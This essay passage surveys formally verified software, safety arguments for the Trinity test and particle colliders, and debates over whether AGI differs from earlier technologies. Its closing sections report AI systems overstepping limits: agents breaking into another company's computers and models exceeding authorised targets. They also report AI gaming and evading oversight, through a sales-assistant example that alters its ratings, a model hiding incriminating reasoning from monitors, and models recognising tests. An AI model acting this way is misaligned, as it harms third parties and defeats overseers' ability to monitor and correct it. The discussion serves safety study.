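A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the programmer forgot to require that the result equal a or b, a program that always returned the largest 32-bit number would pass too. The proof's guarantee also depends on the compiler translating the program correctly into machine instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from a version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux. It compiled a comparison incorrectly, and the resulting program treated 1 as greater than 255.

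### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In 2009 a team in Australia finished verifying seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe three layers in *seL4*. The top layer is a 4,900-line specification of what the kernel does, but not how. The middle layer adds the data structures and algorithms, and the bottom layer is the C code. The team proved that each of the lower two layers does only what the layer above it allows.

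To compare two layers, they defined a relation R that holds between a state σ of the upper layer and a state s of the lower one when the two correspond. They then proved, for every step the lower layer can take:

if R(σ, s) holds and the lower layer moves from s to s′, the upper layer can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

If the layers start in corresponding states, they still correspond after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The team let the user programs in their model do anything, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and it can't be subverted by malformed requests.

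Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, facts that must be true before and after every kernel operation. One is that the links in certain lists always point to the right items. A change anywhere in the kernel might break an invariant, so the team had to check each one against every operation.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with nine spent on general tools and 11 on work specific to seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, which is 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, put the cost at $6 million, compared with an estimated $87 million for a strict conventional security certification. The $87 million figure is based on an industry rule of thumb, and the comparison comes from people promoting the method.

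Trying to prove the code correct was also a very effective way to find bugs. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Heiser also counted about 300 bugs in the design and specification.

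Changing verified software can take a lot of work. One new feature in the seL4 kernel altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel. The seL4 team has nevertheless kept the proof up to date. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) called seL4 the only case in which anyone had maintained a proof of this scale while the software evolved over almost a decade. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that people still disagree considerably about how practical such projects are. AI systems that write proofs may reduce the labour.

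### "Conditions apply"

When Klein and colleagues presented their work in 2009, their opening slide claimed "0 bugs", with an asterisk and the note "conditions apply". They had assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct.

The team has since proved, for some processors, that the compiled program matches the C code, so for those processors it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain. The hardware must work as its makers describe, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The start-up code and about 340 lines of assembly must be correct. The proof that programs cannot read one another's secrets leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The team also assumes that the axioms of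 its logic are consistent and that the proof checker made no mistake, but it considers errors there much less likely.

The top layer of the specification is also looser than a user might expect. The 2009 version allowed the kernel's scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to choose any ready program or none. A useless kernel that never chose a program would have met that requirement. The middle layer rules this out by specifying how the kernel must use priorities.

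The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. They have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. They have an interest in this claim, but the code is public, so a critic who found a counterexample could easily publish it. Outsiders who tested other verified software found a similar pattern.

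### Two searches for bugs in verified software

Yang and colleagues wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result under the language's rules. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method would miss an error that all the compilers shared. Separately written programs had often failed together in earlier experiments, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

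"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on a valid program and also silently produced wrong code. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not cover. Two more arose because the developers' model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

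CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent six years of processor time testing CompCert and could no longer make its latest version produce wrong code. They had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. In a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone working on CompCert reported that Csmith had been useful for finding missing cases, in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Such a failure is less dangerous than silently producing a faulty program.

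Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined software that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. Programmers often make mistakes in such protocols, so verification has a lot to offer. Fonseca and colleagues chose three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, wrote tests, and disrupted the network and file system to see what would happen. They found 16 bugs:

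| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its saved data before safely writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost the data |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved any program at all if the prover had crashed |

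They found no mistakes in the proved protocols, though they spent more than eight months looking. One of the 11 bugs in the top row did arise in code generated from a proved program. The proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when a server tried to catch up on more than 500,000 requests.

It can be hard to say whether a specification is wrong, as IronFleet's handling of repeated requests shows. IronFleet filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug. Whether or not it was one, a user who assumed that "verified" included protection against duplicates would have been mistaken.

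For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warned against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems had many more features and users. Jones (2017) objected in a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the real question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, and that question cannot be settled from the study's data. The compiler study compares products that do the same job, but their developers did not have equal resources either.

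### Provable security

Cryptographers use the term "provable security" for results like Rabin's, which tie the difficulty of breaking a cipher to the difficulty of solving a mathematical problem. In his 1979 cipher, the sender squares the message and divides by a public number, the product of two secret prime numbers. The remainder is the encrypted message. To read it, the receiver has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

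Rabin proved that anyone who could find such roots without the primes could use them to factor n. If n is 77, for example, you could choose 10, square it, and divide 100 by 77, which leaves 23. You then ask the codebreaker for a square root of 23. There are four (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the codebreaker can't know which one you chose. If the answer is 45, you subtract 10 to get 35. The largest factor that 35 and 77 share is 7, so 77 is 7 × 11. An answer of 32 also works, but 10 and 67 don't help. Each attempt therefore has an even chance of success, and you can repeat it with new numbers. This kind of argument is called a reduction because it reduces factoring n to breaking the cipher.

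The same argument explains Rivest's attack, in which the attacker tricks the user into decrypting a chosen message. The user knows the primes and so can find square roots, as the codebreaker in the argument does. An attacker who sends 23 and gets back 45 can factor 77. The argument for the cipher's security against an eavesdropper therefore also gives a method for breaking it when an attacker can get the user to decrypt chosen messages.

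Other attacks also used information that the formal requirements left out. MIRI cites Daniel Bleichenbacher, who in 1998 broke an early version of the RSA cipher by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Attackers have also recovered secrets from a computer's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. Cryptographers now often include chosen messages in their definitions of security, much as aviation regulators revise their rules after accidents.

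### Can people trust a proof that nobody reads?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proof could not do for programs what it does for mathematics. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they find mistakes by reading and discussing the proof, teaching it and using the result in other work. They thought proofs about programs were so long and dull that hardly anyone would do this, so a computer's report that a program was "verified" would give people little reason to believe it. They also expected the specifications of real programs to be long and to keep changing.

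They were right that published proofs often contain mistakes. Gwern Branwen collects examples in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. Ralph Boas, an editor of a journal that reviews mathematical papers, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. She could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

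This is less reassuring for safety than for mathematics. Mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, and nobody gains by making a theorem fail. A developer wants to show that a system is safe, and an attacker looks for a case where it isn't. The faulty proof of the 2007 digital signature scheme, for example, hid a real weakness.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the 1979 argument as "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". The work on seL4 answers it better. A program checks the 200,000 lines of proof, so people need only trust that checker and understand the specification. The checker, Isabelle, has a small critical part and can export proofs for a separate small program to check. Many others use Isabelle too, so it receives the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and his colleagues thought necessary. Their worry about specifications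 has held up better, since few users of seL4 will read 4,900 lines of formal logic. A 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs*, reported Yang and colleagues' favourable findings about CompCert.

Fetzer's 1988 objection about physical computers was more fundamental, because it applies even to a perfect proof that everyone has read. He did accept that people can prove things about an algorithm, or about a program running on an imaginary machine whose behaviour they define.

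Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal calling Fetzer's article irresponsible and dangerous. They protested that people who verify programs already knew the limits of verification. The seL4 developers now state on their website that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world", which concedes Fetzer's main point. But testing gives no absolute guarantee either, so his argument is no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

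Fetzer's worry that the word "verified" might mislead buyers was better founded. In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses, and its promoters described the design as proven. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the chip, sued the ministry in 1991, claiming that the proof was incomplete. The company went out of business before a court could rule on what counted as proof.

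### Where the remaining doubt lies

A machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of error, such as crashes and endless loops, but people must still judge the specification, the assumptions and the checker. Fonseca and colleagues explain the benefit as a kind of redundancy. Proved code can violate its intended properties only if it contains a bug and the verification has a gap that hides that bug. In a hypothetical case with a 50% chance of a serious bug and a 2% chance that the verification would miss it, the chance of both is 1%.

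This calculation is valid only if the two mistakes are independent. A programmer who misunderstands what users need may put the same misunderstanding into the specification and the code, and the proof will then succeed. Having different people write and review the specification helps, as does testing it against what users expect.

Proof has worked best for software that does a precisely defined job. Heiser claimed in 2009 that full verification was feasible for programs of up to about 10,000 lines. Medicines came into use without proof because nobody can write down an exact model of the human body or a complete list of the harms to avoid. Their history therefore does not show that proof is unnecessary where it is possible.

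## What was asked of experiments that might have harmed everyone?

Scientists have several times asked in advance whether an experiment might harm everyone. They demanded more than regulators demand of a medicine or an aircraft, though none of them asked for a formal proof. They wanted a reason to think the disaster could not happen, or strict containment until they had one. They could not rely on testing in the usual way, because a failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

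### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that a nuclear explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from their fusion would make more nitrogen fuse, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Before they exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, his colleagues convinced themselves that this would not happen.

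Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, though it is unclear how closely they followed the wartime calculations. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Fast nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Because air is transparent, most of this radiation escapes without heating the air nearby. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature a bomb can produce, the reaction dies out.

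Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumed that every direct hit caused a reaction, which greatly exaggerated the danger. Even so, the air would have lost energy faster than the reactions released it, although the ratio of loss to gain fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to use up about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear fuel to heat enough air to that temperature. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

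Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) notes that they also mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

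Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, made a simpler argument in a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reissued in 2020. He compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star, where nuclear reactions should be more frequent. Even there, protons react with carbon so slowly that the Sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory supported him in 1979, when they calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

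### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959. According to Kent, she reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold, but John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

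Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, because the 1946 report contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In an interview that Horgan reprints in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe says he had been completely certain that the air would not ignite, and had worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. He had sounded slightly less certain soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

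Kent thinks Compton probably did give the three-in-a-million figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. If so, it shows how much risk he was willing to accept, or later thought he had been willing to accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Taking that risk is hard to reconcile with another remark Buck attributed to him, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Some researchers now want AI companies to calculate a similar probability.

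Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected to taking any such risk. In March 1946, before an underwater bomb test, he worried that the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought an outsider would find the case for running even the slightest risk of such a great catastrophe very weak. He also feared that the public might turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless.

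### Castle Bravo

American weapons scientists made a serious mistake in another calculation about fusion. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Much of the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had treated as almost inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

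Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of a bad model in a hard science. The designers understood the general physics and knew the stakes were high, but they left out a reaction. The ignition argument could have failed in the same way, because it also depended on a list of possible reactions. An error by a factor of 2.5 in the energy gained would have exceeded its smallest margin, a factor of 1.6. But the argument had other protection, since it used a deliberately exaggerated reaction rate and no available bomb could heat enough air. The designers of Castle Bravo had made a best estimate, without such margins.

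### Collisions in space

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State began smashing gold nuclei together, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek publicly dismissed the danger of black holes and said a disaster caused by "strangelets" was not plausible, after which the press asked more questions. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet.

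Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained that strange matter could cause a disaster only if four conditions held: it was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, their stable form had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two.

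They also argued from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking objects in space for billions of years. If such collisions could start a catastrophe, one should already have happened. The argument works best against the fear that a collision might make empty space collapse into a different state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe from which such a change could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 in ten years, so the reviewers put the upper bound on the risk at

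(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. The Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, but a cosmic ray striking the Moon might produce a strangelet moving so fast that it would break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. These collisions could produce slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that forms stars. A star containing one would eventually turn into strange matter, probably in an explosion like a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10^−19 per RHIC collision.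 Over ten years the bound was

10^−19 × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^−8

or 2 in 100 million. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument too. If strangelets decayed after a fraction of a second, they would disappear before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, discussed possible flaws in these bounds, but added that they did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

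### A hundred and twenty expected deaths

A risk of 2 in 100 million sounds negligible, but in his later paper Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

(2 × 10^−8) × (6 × 10^9) = 120

He thought the US government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. On the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. Álvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound on the risk by the world's population.

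Kent treated 120 deaths as an upper bound, not the expected number, because Dar and colleagues had calculated only an upper bound on the risk. But he argued that if a bound is the only reason offered for going ahead, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. Dar and colleagues had also said that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but at the highest annual rate their bound allowed, one dangerous strangelet would be expected in that time.

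In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that bounds of about 1 in 50,000 and even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this claim, they withdrew it and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the government had relied partly on the original version when it approved the collider. The weakest bound in the revised review was about 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

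That bound may be too low. The reviewers derived it from the Moon's survival by, in effect, allowing for one expected disaster during the Moon's lifetime. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. A 95% bound would be about three times higher, because the rule of three allows for three expected disasters.

Kent was right that these bounds were not enough alone, but Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theoretical arguments, which Kent did not try to assess. He accepted that the arguments and the bounds together might be convincing, but warned that they were not independent. The bounds also depended on theory, so if physicists had misunderstood strangelets, both could be wrong.

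### Black holes and old stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, raised similar fears about black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, which could allow the LHC to create microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such black holes to evaporate in about 10^−27 seconds. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered what would happen if they did not evaporate.

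An electrically charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down as it passed through matter, and either the Earth or the Sun would stop it. Since both have survived for billions of years, charged black holes must be harmless. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through, so the Earth's survival is only weak evidence that neutral black holes are harmless. The LHC, however, might produce a neutral one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

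For neutral black holes, Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. They assumed black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth but as slowly as possible inside these stars. The result depended on the distance below which gravity departs from its familiar strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do noticeable damage to the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so the calculation leaves no dangerous case.

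In 2016, Sokolov and Pshirkov extended this kind of analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. They ruled out charged, stable black holes and considered some previously unstudied astrophysical sources of black holes.

### When the argument may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 at a conference. It objects that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is much higher than that figure.

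Ord and colleagues put this objection into a formula. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the second times the chance of the first given the second. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report can supply only this figure. Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

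P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals checked papers as carefully as the best ones do, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a three in 1,000 chance of containing an error.

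Physicists had missed a gap in the safety case for RHIC. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets were destroyed, everyone alive would see no such disaster in their own planet's past. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, because if disasters were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early. Their bound on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was stricter than the 2 in a billion from Dar and colleagues. The gap turned out to be harmless, which shows that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't by itself mean the experiment is dangerous.

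That makes P(X|not A) the hardest number to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial further argument. A physicist could offer a good argument of this kind by replying that a disaster also requires extra dimensions of the right kind and stable, neutral black holes, all of which seem unlikely even if one paper contains mistakes.

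Critics worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall risk would be about one in 10 million, still a hundred times higher than the report's estimate.

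A second argument can reduce the risk if it does not share the first one's flaws. In the example above, adding an independent argument as reliable as the first would cut the extra risk from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for offering several layers of argument, but still wanted other experts to check the work and a separate team to try to show that the LHC was dangerous.

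### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers apparently kept to it. They had no evidence that the experiments were dangerous and no good evidence that the experiments were safe.

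In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets or specially built laboratories. For many experiments they also wanted biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed rules for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment.

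The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the simplest precautions or were exempt. Researchers had gained experience without any known harm, and they had tested some of the original fears. In one experiment, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Containment let researchers gather this evidence while limiting the harm if they were wrong. Physicists could not run a similarly contained test of whether the atmosphere would ignite or a black hole would consume the Earth, so they had to rely more on theory and on what had already happened in nature.

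### Who judged the evidence

The people who judged these risks usually had an interest in going ahead. The bomb project's scientists assessed the danger of ignition in secret. Brookhaven chose the RHIC reviewers, Mangano worked at CERN, and many of those at Asilomar wanted to do the research they were regulating. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit by opponents of the LHC in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits in advance and experts with no stake in an experiment to help assess it.

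Still, these cases weaken the argument that precedent justifies developing AGI under ordinary safety standards, because scientists did treat their work as special when they took seriously the possibility that it might harm everyone. Physicists used deduction, but they applied it to models of nature based on observation, and none of their arguments was a formal proof. People who demand such a proof for AGI are asking for something nobody demanded of the atomic bomb, the colliders or recombinant DNA.

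## Does AGI differ from earlier technologies in ways that matter?

Critics of the argument from precedent usually raise six differences between AGI and earlier technologies. Each has a precedent, but no earlier technology combined them all. Tests of AI are less informative because AI systems can often recognise a test, no settled theory predicts what their training will produce, and stronger systems may not behave like the weaker ones researchers have studied. AI that improves AI could also leave too little time for testing. The stakes are higher because a failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it, and because the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

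Researchers already know that AI systems recognise when they are being tested, and that theory about these systems is lacking. The claims about stronger systems, runaway AI research and a fatal first failure depend on forecasts that experts dispute.

### The case for treating AI as ordinary

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, both of which they consider normal. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people reorganise their work around the products. The last step is slow. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and airlines change even more slowly because their mistakes can kill people.

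Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to notice problems and fix them. They also argue that greater intelligence does not automatically give a system more power. In their view, an AI system will control important decisions only if people let it, and people will first want to see it work reliably where less is at stake. They regard a system that behaves well only in tests as an important but solvable engineering problem.

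Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, compared AI with jet aircraft in 2024. Nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make a long-haul airliner safe, because the jet engine hadn't been invented. Airliners later became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering, without any special recipe for safety. The comparison holds in one respect, since engineers need something to work on. But it assumes that AI's early failures will be like those of the Comet, an early jet airliner whose crashes killed dozens of people and left wreckage for investigators to study.

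AI developers make a similar case. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers can study some safety problems only in large, capable models. In 2025 OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a single leap but now expected gradual steps, in which developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view because they sell such systems, but they also have results that support it. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the new GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own use of Astra shaped the safeguards it released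 with the model.

Medicine also relies on learning from limited exposure. The method works if people survive the early failures and the technology behaves in use much as it did in tests.

### A failure that nobody survives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, say that people would not survive. According to *Book Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the "It" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans, built in roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques.

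Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before any system could kill everyone and the time after. They argue that developers can correct their mistakes in the first period, but in the second their methods must work on the first try, in conditions where nobody could test them beforehand. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another's expected metric. A single test of the whole system would have exposed the mistake, but the only such test was the flight itself.

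After losing a probe, NASA could send another, and it could make the Space Shuttle safer by studying its failures. A technology that could kill everyone would have to be as reliable from the start as other technologies become only after years of accidents. Navaie adds that nobody can ethically test an AI system to failure if the failure might be a disaster for civilisation, whereas investigators could burst a Comet airliner's cabin in a water tank.

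Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, rejects the division into before and after. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* he calls it "anti empirical" because it seems to let people dismiss any encouraging result as coming from the time before. He expects AI to improve continuously. If so, accidents will become common well before any system has the intelligence, the bad aims and the unmonitored power to kill everyone, and developers will have more than one chance.

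Barak is probably right that smaller accidents will come first, because weaker systems already cause some. But someone must also act on these warnings. NASA took the Shuttle's damaged seals as reassurance, and Merck was slow to withdraw rofecoxib. AI developers would have to do better, and repair the cause of each accident, not just the behaviour that drew attention to it.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

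Early accidents also help prevent later ones only if the same faults cause both. A commenter replying to Barak on *A non-review* argued that testing a system that could not take over the world is very different from testing one that could. The weaker system has nothing to gain by turning against people, so its good behavior is little evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance of succeeding.

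A stronger system might also behave differently without any such calculation. Suppose a company trains an AI sales assistant to earn high ratings from customers. A weak assistant can earn them only by being helpful. A much more capable one might find a way to alter the ratings, pursuing the same goal by a method its makers never saw in testing.

The Millennium Bridge was stable until the crowd on it passed a critical size, but Arup's engineers learned to calculate that size. AI researchers have no comparable formula to predict whether there is a point at which an AI system's behavior would change, or where that point would be.

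People who favour learning by building can answer that developers regularly extrapolate from one model to the next and can check whether they were right. Each new model is a little stronger than the last, so a tendency to deceive should first appear in models that are bad at deceiving. This is a good reply as long as the steps stay small and developers can still see what the system is doing.

OpenAI's results from September 2026 give some support to both sides. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also harder to monitor. One of the main ways OpenAI checks its models is by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. This check became less reliable with Astra, which had more control over its reasoning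 and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI notes that the findings about monitoring come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

### Tests that a system can recognise

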